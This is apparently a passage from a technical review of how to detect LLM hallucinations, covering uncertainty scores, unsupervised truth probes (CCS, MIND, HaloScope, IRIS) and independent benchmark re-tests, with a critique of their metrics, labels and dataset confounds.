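The averages combine very different results. With Mistral-7B Instruct, spilled energy reached 0.918 on TriviaQA but 0.490 on Winogrande, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Probes did much better when they were trained and tested on the same benchmark. In that setting, with Llama-3 8B Instruct, they beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks, by 17 to 48 points.

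The logit is a weak baseline. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested similar scores on Mistral-7B. On five datasets, the highest logit among the tokens that state the answer had an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.58, while the lowest probability among those tokens had 0.58 to 0.85. Much of spilled energy's advantage over the logit might therefore disappear if it were compared with the lowest probability, which takes equally little compute.

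Labels also influenced the choice of method. When an answer has several tokens, the detector has to combine their scores, and Minut and colleagues preferred the minimum because it gave the best results overall. For a related score they tested, marginal energy, the AUROC with Llama-3 8B Instruct on IMDB, a film review classification task, was 0.856 using the maximum and 0.144 using the minimum. The two figures add up to exactly 1, as they do for every other model on that dataset. This is probably because the answers have a single token, so the maximum and minimum are the same number, and the two versions differ only in whether a high value is treated as a sign of hallucination. Choosing the better version then means using labels to solve the sign problem.

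Spilled energy gives false alarms on correct text, especially at punctuation marks and the first words of sentences. Minut and colleagues explain that many tokens could plausibly come next at those points, which inflates the score. As in the example of the date, the high score reflects uncertainty about wording rather than about facts.

Their remedy is to score only the tokens that state the exact answer, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* had found that trained probes also detect errors best at these tokens. The method needs no training, but finding these tokens takes an extra call to the LLM to ask for a brief answer.

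The results depend on this step. Minut and colleagues report that it improves the AUROC for spilled energy by 24%, to an average of 0.733. Without it, the AUROC would be about 0.59 if the 24% is a relative gain, or 0.49, no better than chance, if it is in percentage points. A biography with twenty separate claims has no single exact answer, so it's unclear how a user would apply the method there.

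In a more controlled test, Minut and colleagues compared correct sums of 13-digit numbers with sums they had altered. Spilled energy separated the two well, even when the alteration was between 1 and 10. But the models had not made these errors themselves, and a model may give a low probability to a wrong digit that someone else inserted and a high probability to its own mistakes. Similarly, in translation, source contribution did better on provoked hallucinations than on natural ones.

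### The distribution of entropy and a theorem about long answers

Villani and colleagues look at how entropy varies over the tokens of an answer. They pool the token entropies from a reference set of answers and compute *F*<sub>0</sub>(*h*), the share of reference tokens with an entropy of at most *h*. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) combines the mean and the maximum entropy of a new answer:

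CES = √(*F*<sub>0</sub>(mean entropy) × *F*<sub>0</sub>(maximum entropy))

If an answer's mean entropy exceeds that of 80% of reference tokens and its maximum exceeds that of 95%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. A high score suggests a hallucination. Including the maximum reduces the dilution problem, because one very uncertain token can raise the score of a long answer.

The reference set should contain only correct answers, which requires labels, but an unsupervised version uses all answers. In the detailed results for Llama-3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, the AUROCs of the two versions differ by at most 0.002. That makes sense because *F*<sub>0</sub> only turns entropies into percentiles, and a few hallucinations in the reference set barely affect the order of those percentiles.

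Villani and colleagues prove that the false positive rate and the share of missed hallucinations both fall towards zero as the number of samples grows. A sample here is one token of the answer under test, so collecting more answers doesn't help. The theorem assumes that:

- the token entropies of a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution, and those of a hallucinated answer are independent draws from another;
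- hallucinations have a higher mean entropy than correct answers;
- the highest entropy that can occur in a hallucination is above the highest that can occur in a correct answer;
- the builder sets the threshold using values that lie between the two means and between the two maxima.

For an answer of *m* tokens, the false positive rate is then at most

exp(−2*m*(*μ* − *μ*<sub>0</sub>)² / (log *d*)²)

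where *μ*<sub>0</sub> is the mean entropy of correct answers, *μ* is the chosen cut-off for the mean, and *d* is the size of the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a cut-off 0.5 above *μ*<sub>0</sub>. The bound is 96% for 10 tokens and 70% for 100, and only reaches 5% at about 830 tokens. Villani and colleagues capped answers at 128 or 256 tokens. At 256, the theorem still allows a false positive rate of 40%.

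These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. If a detector uses only the 20 most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, the bound for a 100-token answer falls to 0.4%. But that result depends on the generous cut-off. With a cut-off 0.1 above the mean, the bound is back to 80%.

The measured difference between correct and hallucinated answers gives a more realistic estimate. In the median experiment, their mean token entropies differed by 0.19 standard deviations. If tokens were independent and their average roughly normal, a detector using mean entropy would have an FPR at 90% recall of about 75% for a 10-token answer and 26% for a 100-token answer. It would need about 230 tokens to reach 5%, far more than a one-line answer contains. Villani and colleagues warn that CES is weak below 10 tokens.

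An obscure subject may raise the entropy of every token in a correct answer. The tokens are then not independent, so averaging over a longer answer doesn't remove the effect. The theorem also assumes that every token in a hallucinated answer is drawn from the hallucinated distribution. But if a 300-token answer contains one wrong date, nearly all its tokens belong to correct text, and the mean entropy may look normal.

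The condition on the maximum is also doubtful. It implies that some entropy values occur in hallucinations but never in correct answers, yet the first word of a correct sentence can have very high entropy. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not strictly hold but expect it to hold approximately.

In the experiments, CES was only slightly better than perplexity. Averaged over the eight datasets, CES had an AUROC of 0.665 and perplexity 0.660 for Llama-3 8B Instruct, and 0.678 and 0.674 for GPT-4o-mini. The experiments used the same 500 answers to build the reference distribution and to measure performance, and an LLM judge supplied the labels. CES needs one pass and access to token probabilities, and its unsupervised version matched or beat most of the sampling methods tested. Its low compute requirement may therefore be a better reason to use it than the theorem.

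### Cost and expected false alarms

The table gives estimates of the FPR at 90% recall, calculated from some of these AUROCs using the earlier normal model. The CSQA results are for Llama-3.2-3B Instruct and the TriviaQA results are for Llama-3 8B Instruct.

| Score | Dataset | AUROC | Estimated FPR at 90% recall | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | CSQA | 0.632 | 79% | none |
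| Semantic entropy | CSQA | 0.606 | 82% | three sampled answers, comparison of meanings |
| NCI | CSQA | 0.661 | 76% | about 2% more time per token |
| fDBD, tuned *k* | CSQA | 0.692 | 72% | about 2% more time per token |
| Perplexity | TriviaQA | 0.727 | 67% | none |
| CES, unsupervised | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 68% | none after building the reference set |
| EigenScore | TriviaQA | 0.744 | 64% | several sampled answers |
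| Spilled energy | TriviaQA | 0.871 | 38% | one prompt to find the exact answer |

The spilled-energy figure comes from Minut and colleagues and the other TriviaQA figures from Villani and colleagues, and the two groups used different prompts and labels. Spilled energy also benefited from being computed on only the answer tokens, which might improve perplexity too. We therefore can't attribute the gap between 38% and 67% to the formula alone.

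In the median experiment by Villani and colleagues, 27% of answers were hallucinations. At that base rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 72% FPR, the estimate for fDBD on CSQA, would have a precision of 32%, barely above the 27% from flagging every answer. Spilled energy, with an FPR of 38%, would have a precision of 47%, so more than half of its flags would still be false alarms.

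## Truthfulness: finding it in unlabelled outputs

Uncertainty scores miss falsehoods that a model states confidently. Some researchers claim that hidden states encode whether a statement is true, separately from how confidently the model writes it. A detector that could read this might catch a model repeating a false claim from its prompt after learning the correct fact in training, but it couldn't catch the error if the model had learned only the false version.

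Hidden states also encode topic, sentiment, length and much else. To find truth among these without labels, the detector's builder has to assume something about how truth differs from the rest.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from a fact of logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on yes-or-no questions without their answers:

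1. The builders turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The model reads both texts, and the builders record a hidden state for each.
3. They subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the final word.
4. They train a probe to turn each hidden state into a probability that the text is true, *p*<sub>yes</sub> or *p*<sub>no</sub>.

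The training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = (*p*<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>))² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 for the cats question, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both would make the loss 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of *p*<sub>yes</sub> and 1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>, which is 0.85 here.

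The loss would also be 0.05 if the probe gave "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9, so CCS has the sign problem described earlier. Burns and colleagues evaluated both readings of each probe on the test set and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also outlined a way to determine the sign without labels, using statements joined by "and".

The tests covered six models, now long outdated, on ten datasets in which each answer was correct equally often. The averages exclude one model because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

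Burns and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to hallucination detection. They began the prompts with wrongly answered questions to encourage the models to answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe on the same model stayed accurate, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's hidden states apparently still contained correct answers that its output no longer gave.

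### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Features other than truth can also satisfy the CCS loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do so perfectly. For example, a probe could answer "Yes" with certainty to every question that mentions an animal and "No" to all others. For "Are cats reptiles?", it would assign a probability of 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". The probabilities sum to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero even though the answer is wrong.

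The proof shows that such probes exist but leaves open whether training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

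In a more realistic version, each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have registered only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, rather than her opinion. In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies too, while the simpler methods mostly gave correct ones.

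A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods failed to find them. The third premise, that a detector can read the trace without labels, therefore failed here. In ordinary use, a retrieved document or a user's stated belief could have the same effect as Alice's opinion, and a CCS probe might then detect what the document or user claims.

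Later work has not solved this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that step 3 removes only the most prominent difference within each pair, and the next most prominent may not be knowledge. It proposes grouping similar pairs and subtracting the averages within each group.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several alternatives on Llama 3.1 models. One test used political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods detected the leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. A second test involved detecting malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Training data for hallucination detectors has the same imbalance wherever hallucinations are rare.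 The third test used questions without a definite answer. No method did reliably well on the three challenges, and combining several methods only partly helped.

Mutually consistent labels can also miss the intended concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that the model can predict well from one another. One test of the method's limits used poem pairs built so that the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model linked the sun to the quality of a poem.

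### MIND: labels from unfinished articles

MIND, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, proposed, obtains its training labels from Wikipedia:

1. The builders cut an article off just before a randomly chosen named entity, such as a person, place or prize.
2. The LLM continues the text to the end of the sentence, and the builders record its hidden states.
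3. If the continuation begins with the entity from the article, an automatic rule labels it correct. If the entity does not appear anywhere in it, the rule labels it a hallucination.
4. The builders train a small neural network to predict these labels from the last layer's hidden state at the last token.

Suppose an article says that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and the builders cut it off before "Nobel Prize". The LLM's continuation is accurately labelled "correct" if it writes "Nobel Prize" and "hallucination" if it writes "Fields Medal".

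On test continuations by Llama-2-13B-Chat, the network matched the rule's labels about 71% of the time. Su and colleagues seem to have chosen the layer and the network's size by agreement with these automatic labels, and to have used human judgements only in the final test. For that test, they built a dataset called HELM, in which annotators checked about 3,400 sentences by six LLMs. HELM closely resembles the training data because it also consists of continued Wikipedia articles, though different ones.

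Su and colleagues report an "AUC" for each detector without naming the curve. It may not be AUROC, since one entropy score had an AUC of 0.70 on GPT-J's sentences but a correlation of −0.03 with the human labels. The correlations are easier to interpret. MIND's ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across the six models, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT. Under the normal model used earlier, MIND's correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.83 and false positive rates of 48% to 63% at 90% recall.

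MIND's main practical advantage is speed. It added about 3% to the time Llama-2-7B-Chat took to answer, while SelfCheckGPT took at least ten times as long as generating the answer.

MIND requires training a separate detector for each LLM. On sentences from Llama-2-7B-Chat, its correlation was 0.49 when Llama had generated the training text itself, but 0.24 when OPT-6.7B had generated the text and Llama had only processed it.

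### HaloScope: structure in a mixture of answers

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, used the answers that an LLM produces in ordinary use. These form a mixture in which an unknown share *π* are hallucinations and the rest are true. HaloScope tries to separate the two groups as follows:

1. The builders record one hidden state for each question and answer, and subtract the average of all of them.
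2. They apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Each direction *v<sub>j</sub>* comes with a singular value *σ<sub>j</sub>*, which is larger when the variation along it is larger.
3. They score each hidden state *f* by how far it lies from the average along the top *k* directions:

score = (1/*k*) Σ *σ<sub>j</sub>* (*f* · *v<sub>j</sub>*)²

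4. They label answers that score above a threshold *T* as hallucinations and the others as true.
5. They train a probe on these pseudo-labels and use it to judge new answers.

The score relies on hallucinations lying further from the average than true answers do. Du and colleagues consider this realistic when most answers are true. As a simplified example, suppose all true answers lie at 0 along the top direction and all hallucinations at 10. If 30% are hallucinations, the average is 3 and the squared distances are 9 for true answers and 49 for hallucinations, so hallucinations score higher. If 70% are hallucinations, the average is 7 and the scores swap. At 50%, both groups score 25 and the method can't separate them.

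The assumption can also fail when hallucinations are rare, because the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to truth. If a tenth of the answers are about chemistry and the rest are about sport, the chemistry answers may lie furthest from the average whether they are true or false.

The table shows AUROC for Llama-2-7B-Chat on four question-answering datasets. The last two supply a passage with each question. The CCS figures are for a version that Du and colleagues trained on the same answers as HaloScope.

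| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| CCS | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |

On TruthfulQA, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786, slightly below the 0.810 of a probe trained on labelled answers. Under the normal model, that still implies a false positive rate of about 56% at 90% recall. HaloScope's 0.940 on TyDiQA-GP implies about 18%.

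The TruthfulQA result is uncertain because the test set has only about 200 questions. The AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.786 when Du and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled answers from 500 to 512. Much of that gain is probably chance, since twelve extra answers are unlikely to make that much difference.

The comparison also depends on how answers are judged correct. The first measure automatically compared each answer with a reference answer. Switching to a second measure, based on shared word sequences, lowered perplexity's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.568 to 0.426 and raised EigenScore's from 0.519 to 0.673. HaloScope still scored highest, at 0.742, but the ranking of the other detectors changed considerably.

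HaloScope uses no labels for training, but Du and colleagues used 100 questions with reference answers to tune the layer, the number of directions *k* and the threshold *T*. The pseudo-labels depend on all three settings, so the published results don't show how well HaloScope would work if a builder had to guess those settings.

Directions found on one dataset seem to work on another. With directions from TriviaQA, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.763, close to the 0.786 with TruthfulQA's own directions. But Du and colleagues trained the probe on unlabelled TruthfulQA answers in both cases, so this doesn't test whether a finished detector transfers. They acknowledge that HaloScope is less accurate when the unlabelled data differ greatly from the test data. More recently, *PARALLAX* tested its own versions of MIND and HaloScope, which differ from the originals, and found that they scored near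 chance on most of its datasets.

### IRIS: asking the model to check

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, argue that earlier detectors rely on proxies that have little to do with truth. In their example, an LLM continues a Wikipedia article with "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal". The sentence is true, but MIND's rule labels it a hallucination because the article names a different entity at that point. A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise departures from Wikipedia's wording rather than errors.

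Their own method, IRIS, takes its labels from an LLM's judgement of each statement:

1. The LLM reasons step by step about whether the statement is true and ends with a verdict.
2. The builders record the last layer's hidden state at the last token of this response.
3. The LLM states a probability from 0 to 1 that the statement is true. This number is the pseudo-label, called "soft" because it can take any value in that range.
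4. The builders train a small neural network to predict the pseudo-label from the hidden state.

Because some pseudo-labels are wrong, the training target is a weighted average of the pseudo-label and the network's current prediction. With a weight of 0.8 on the pseudo-label, a statement with a pseudo-label of 0.2 and a current prediction of 0.9 has a target of 0.34. The loss function also has a second term that limits the effect of labels that differ greatly from the network's predictions.

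Srey and colleagues tested IRIS with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets. True-False consists mostly of simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's answers to harder questions, and HELM is the dataset that Su and colleagues built. The table shows the percentage of statements that each method classified correctly.

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
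|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own verdict, with reasoning | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| CCS | 63.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| MIND | 52.4% | 50.7% | 54.1% |
| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Same probe, trained with true labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

IRIS clearly beat the earlier label-free probes, although the comparison puts MIND at a disadvantage. MIND uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, but here Llama processed text from other sources. Su and colleagues had found that MIND does much worse in that situation.

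A detector can also have high accuracy when it has learned almost nothing. On the open-domain part of HaluEval2, IRIS and two probes trained with true labels all scored 93.22%. Most likely, all three gave every statement the same verdict, flagging either all of them or none, and that verdict happened to be right for 93.22% of the statements. Srey and colleagues don't report false positive rates, so the table doesn't show how many true statements IRIS flags.

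When Srey and colleagues trained IRIS on one topic and tested it on another, its accuracy fell by only 3.1 points on average, but the results for individual pairs of topics varied widely. Training on statements about cities instead of text by the Falcon model lowered accuracy on Falcon's text from 67.6% to 57.1%. Training on education instead of biomedicine raised accuracy on biomedicine from 59.6% to 65.7%.

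IRIS also needs little data. Trained on only 32 unlabelled statements, it had an average accuracy of 84.6% on True-False. With 32 statements generated by Llama itself, it reached 86.3%. But labels may have influenced its settings. Srey and colleagues say the weight on the pseudo-labels needs careful tuning, and they compared weights by accuracy on HELM, which uses human labels.

IRIS takes much more computation than MIND, because the LLM has to write out its reasoning about every statement.

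### When pseudo-labels are wrong in a systematic way

MIND, HaloScope and IRIS all train a probe on labels that are sometimes wrong. How much these errors harm the probe depends on whether they follow a pattern.

Suppose an LLM produces 1,000 statements, of which 200 are hallucinations and 800 are true. An automatic rule labels all 200 hallucinations correctly but also labels 80 of the true statements as hallucinations. If it picks those 80 at random, nothing in their hidden states sets them apart from the other 720. A probe that can recognise true statements will therefore give each one a probability of about 0.1 of being a hallucination, because about 10% of them have that label. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all 800 as true, which makes it more accurate than the labels it learned from.

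Now assume the 80 are true statements about obscure subjects, and the rule labels every such statement a hallucination. The hidden states probably reflect how obscure a subject is, so the probe can learn this pattern along with the pattern for actual hallucinations. It then flags the same 80 true statements, a false positive rate of 10%. Of its 280 flags, 80 are false alarms, so its precision is 71%.

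| | Random errors | Errors on obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| True statements with a wrong label | 80 | 80 |
| True statements that the probe flags | 0 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 10% |

More unlabelled data would not help in the second case, because the rule would make the same mistake on every new obscure statement. The overall rate also understates the problem for someone who asks only about obscure subjects, who would see a flag on every correct answer.

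IRIS's weighted average offers little protection against such errors. It moves a label towards the network's prediction, which helps if the two differ. If the network has already learned to give obscure true statements a probability of 0.1, and their pseudo-label is also 0.1, the target stays at 0.1.

All three detectors could plausibly make this kind of error:

- MIND's rule penalises true continuations that differ from Wikipedia's. These should be most common where a sentence could continue in many ways, so the probe may learn to flag open-ended sentences.
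- HaloScope's score penalises hidden states far from the average, which may include those of true answers on unusual subjects.
- IRIS's pseudo-label is low when the LLM is unsure, as it may be about a true fact that it rarely met in training.

None of the three studies measured false positives separately for common and rare facts, so the size of the effect is unknown. HaloScope's probe did beat its raw score on all four datasets, which suggests that at least some of the errors in its pseudo-labels were random enough for training to reduce their effect.

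### Whether IRIS's own label tracks truth

A model's stated confidence that a sentence is true is a better proxy for truth than a match with Wikipedia. On True-False, IRIS came within a point of the probe trained on correct labels. In a test similar to the one with Alice, Srey and colleagues added "I think the answer is false" to every request for a verdict, and IRIS's average accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 88.9%.

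The probe can classify a statement correctly when the LLM's own verdict is wrong. In one case, Llama's reasoning about how giant anteaters walk was correct, but its final answer labelled a true statement about their gait as false, while the probe classified the statement as true.

But IRIS's label has the same weakness as the uncertainty scores in the previous section. If the LLM has learned a myth as fact, IRIS will probably train the probe to classify the myth as true.

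The published tests may understate this weakness. Llama-3.1-8B checked sentences that people or other LLMs had written, and it could catch an error whenever it had learned the correct fact. A model that checks its own answers is more likely to share the false belief that caused the error. The main experiments did not cover this case, which is the one that matters for an internal detector.

The label can also fail because of the prompt used to obtain it. When Srey and colleagues requested confidence values with misleading prompts, all the values fell to zero and the pseudo-labels became useless for training. A poorly worded request had the same effect on most mathematics problems.

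Other confidence measures can work better or worse, depending on the data. Srey and colleagues replaced the stated probability with SAR, an uncertainty score computed from ten sampled responses. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 73.9% on True-False but rose from 70.6% to 74.4% on HaluEval2. Without labels, a builder couldn't tell which measure to use.

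## What independent re-tests of these detectors found

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from the researchers who designed the detectors. They chose the datasets, the labels and often the settings, so a high AUROC may partly reflect those choices. Other groups have since run many of the same detectors under common conditions, and several label-free ones did much worse than in the original papers. These groups also found ways a detector can score well without detecting hallucinations.

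### Prepared answers and freely generated ones

*PARALLAX*, a May 2026 preprint by Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu, compares 22 detection methods on six datasets. It covers 12 open models but tests all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B.

In four of the datasets, the model reads answers prepared in advance. HaluEval, for example, pairs a correct answer with a hallucinated one. If the two differ in style, a detector can separate them without finding any sign of error in the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured this with a control called TXTEMB, which only compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

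This control has an unfair advantage because the reference is the correct answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the prompts in these four datasets also contain the correct answer, but a user's prompt would not. Still, a detector can do well on HaluEval without either the reference or the generating model's internal signals. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that reached 0.96 by reading only the context and the answer. It may have checked the answer against the context, so its score doesn't prove that HaluEval is flawed.

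In a more direct test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu had Llama answer the HaluEval questions itself. The AUROC of DRIFT, their own probe trained on labelled answers, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of the drop may instead be because a model's own mistakes are harder to recognise than errors ChatGPT wrote on request. Either way, 0.96 is a poor guide to how well DRIFT would work on the model's own output.

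Prepared answers did not help the label-free detectors much. MIND scored 0.48 on HaluEval and HaloScope 0.50, both no better than chance.

*PARALLAX* describes the answers in the other two datasets as freely generated. Human experts labelled those in RAGTruth, and an automatic judge labelled those in HaluBench, which covers several fields. The table shows AUROC for some of the detectors. HalluShift measures how much the direction of the hidden state changes between two layers, and SAPLMA is a supervised probe from 2023.

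| Detector | Trained on labels | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | no | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MIND | no | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HalluShift | no | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | yes | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Taken at face value, the results show that none of these detectors works on RAGTruth, with or without labels. On HaluBench, the hidden states contain usable information, but the label-free methods extract little of it. Under the normal model used earlier, an AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to a false positive rate of 27% at 90% recall, and an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to 75%. Detectors that use labels don't need many of them, since SAPLMA came close to its best result on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers.

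Two of the scores are well below chance. Reversing HalluShift on HaluBench would raise its AUROC from 0.31 to 0.69, slightly above MIND's. The other low score belongs to activation variance, which measures how much the hidden states differ across ten sampled answers. It scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA but 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench, so no single direction works for all three datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the errors in TruthfulQA are common myths, which the model repeats with little variation. This fits the sign problem described earlier, but it is odd for a method they describe as a probe trained on the variances, because a probe trained with labels should learn the direction.

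### Weaknesses of PARALLAX

Some of the low scores may not reflect how well the original detectors work, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe versions that work differently. Their MIND takes its pseudo-labels from the model's entropy instead of from Wikipedia. Their HaloScope measures reconstruction error, which is what remains of a hidden state after removing its components along the main directions, whereas the original scores the components along those directions. Suppose a hidden state lies 10 units from the average along the top direction and 1 unit away in all other directions combined. The original would use the 10 and flag the answer as suspicious, while the reconstruction error would be only 1. The preprint also mentions an April 2026 re-run with "corrected official code", but doesn't make clear which detectors this covers.

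INSIDE may have failed for a different reason. It compares several randomly sampled answers, but the preprint's appendix gives a temperature of 0 for all generation, which removes the randomness. If the samples are identical within every question, all questions get the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.50. INSIDE scored 0.50 on four of the six datasets, but its scores of 0.59 and 0.55 on the other two suggest that some samples differed.

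RAGTruth's expert labels apply to answers written by particular, mostly older models, so Llama-3.3-70B probably processed those answers rather than writing its own. This would put MIND at a disadvantage, as in the IRIS comparison.

The text and tables of the preprint disagree in several places:

- According to the text, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. The main table includes 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM, a supervised probe.
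- The text describes MIND and HaloScope as near chance on HaluBench, with a range of 0.49 to 0.62, but the table gives both 0.67. Even if the test used only the 100 held-out answers, 0.67 would be almost three standard errors above chance.
- TXTEMB scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the main table and about 0.50 in a figure. If 0.77 is right, HaluBench has the same weakness as the datasets with prepared answers.
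- A label-free method that compares an answer with deliberately corrupted versions of it scores 0.54 on HaluEval in one table and 0.97 in another.

The preprint is therefore good evidence that prepared answers can inflate scores. It is weak evidence about how any particular label-free detector performs.

### A second comparison with different results

OpenHalDet, which Li and colleagues released in June 2026, re-tests many of the same detectors. One of its authors, Sharon Li, also co-wrote HaloScope, so it isn't an independent test of that method. Each model generated its own answers, GPT-4o-mini labelled them using reference answers, and every detector scored the same answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The last column averages several question-answering datasets.

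| Detector | Trained on labels | RAGTruth | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | no | 0.62–0.74 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.51–0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| EigenScore | no | 0.53–0.56 | 0.59–0.64 |
| CCS | no | 0.54–0.57 | 0.54–0.62 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.57–0.61 | 0.57–0.61 |
| MIND | no | 0.63–0.84 | 0.75–0.78 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.70–0.78 | 0.74–0.81 |

HaloScope and EigenScore performed poorly in both comparisons. In OpenHalDet, they did worse than perplexity on RAGTruth and on question answering with every model. HaloScope's low scores are especially informative because one of its designers took part.

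The comparisons disagree about MIND and SAPLMA on RAGTruth, where *PARALLAX* found both near chance. In OpenHalDet, MIND beat perplexity on question answering with all four models, and on RAGTruth it beat even SAPLMA with both Qwen models. This is the best result for a label-free internal detector in either comparison. An AUROC of 0.78 would still mean many false alarms, with a false positive rate of about 58% at 90% recall under the normal model.

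OpenHalDet may also overstate the performance of detectors that don't use labels. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in its main table is below 0.50. Chance alone should push some weak detectors below that level, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found several far below it. One explanation is that Li and colleagues reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC came out below 0.50, which would require labels.

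### Recognising the task instead of the hallucination

A detector can also score well on RAGTruth by telling tasks apart, because the dataset mixes three tasks and models hallucinate far more often in one of them, writing text from structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues tested whether this explains the high scores of ReDeEP, the detector that compares attention to the documents with the contribution of the feed-forward networks. The table shows their results for Llama-2 7B and the hallucination rates in the test set, which equal the published precision of a detector that flagged everything.

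| Task | Hallucinated answers | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text from structured data | 82% | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 35% | 0.64 |
| Summaries | 34% | 0.58 |
| All three together | 50% | 0.73 |

ReDeEP scored higher on the mixture than on any single task. This can happen because the overall AUROC also counts pairs in which the hallucination comes from one task and the correct answer from another. A detector ranks most of these pairs correctly if it gives higher scores to answers based on structured data.

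Dubanowska and colleagues then built a rule that flags every answer based on structured data and passes everything else. The rule ignores the content of the answers, yet its AUROC was 0.71, just below the published scores for two versions of ReDeEP (0.73 and 0.75) and slightly above SAPLMA's (0.70). It scores this well because answers based on structured data contain hallucinations more often than the other answers do. With equal numbers of answers per task, the rule catches 54% of all hallucinations and flags only 12% of the correct answers.

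A detector that reads hidden states can easily tell which task a prompt comes from. The structured data comes in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names, and a simple probe on Llama's last layer identified those prompts perfectly. This might also help explain the disagreement over RAGTruth. *PARALLAX* describes its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so it may have left out the structured-data task. OpenHalDet's main results don't separate the tasks.

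Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All the detectors except ReDeEP learned from human labels. Most failed on SQuAD, as would be expected of detectors that had learned to recognise tasks.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
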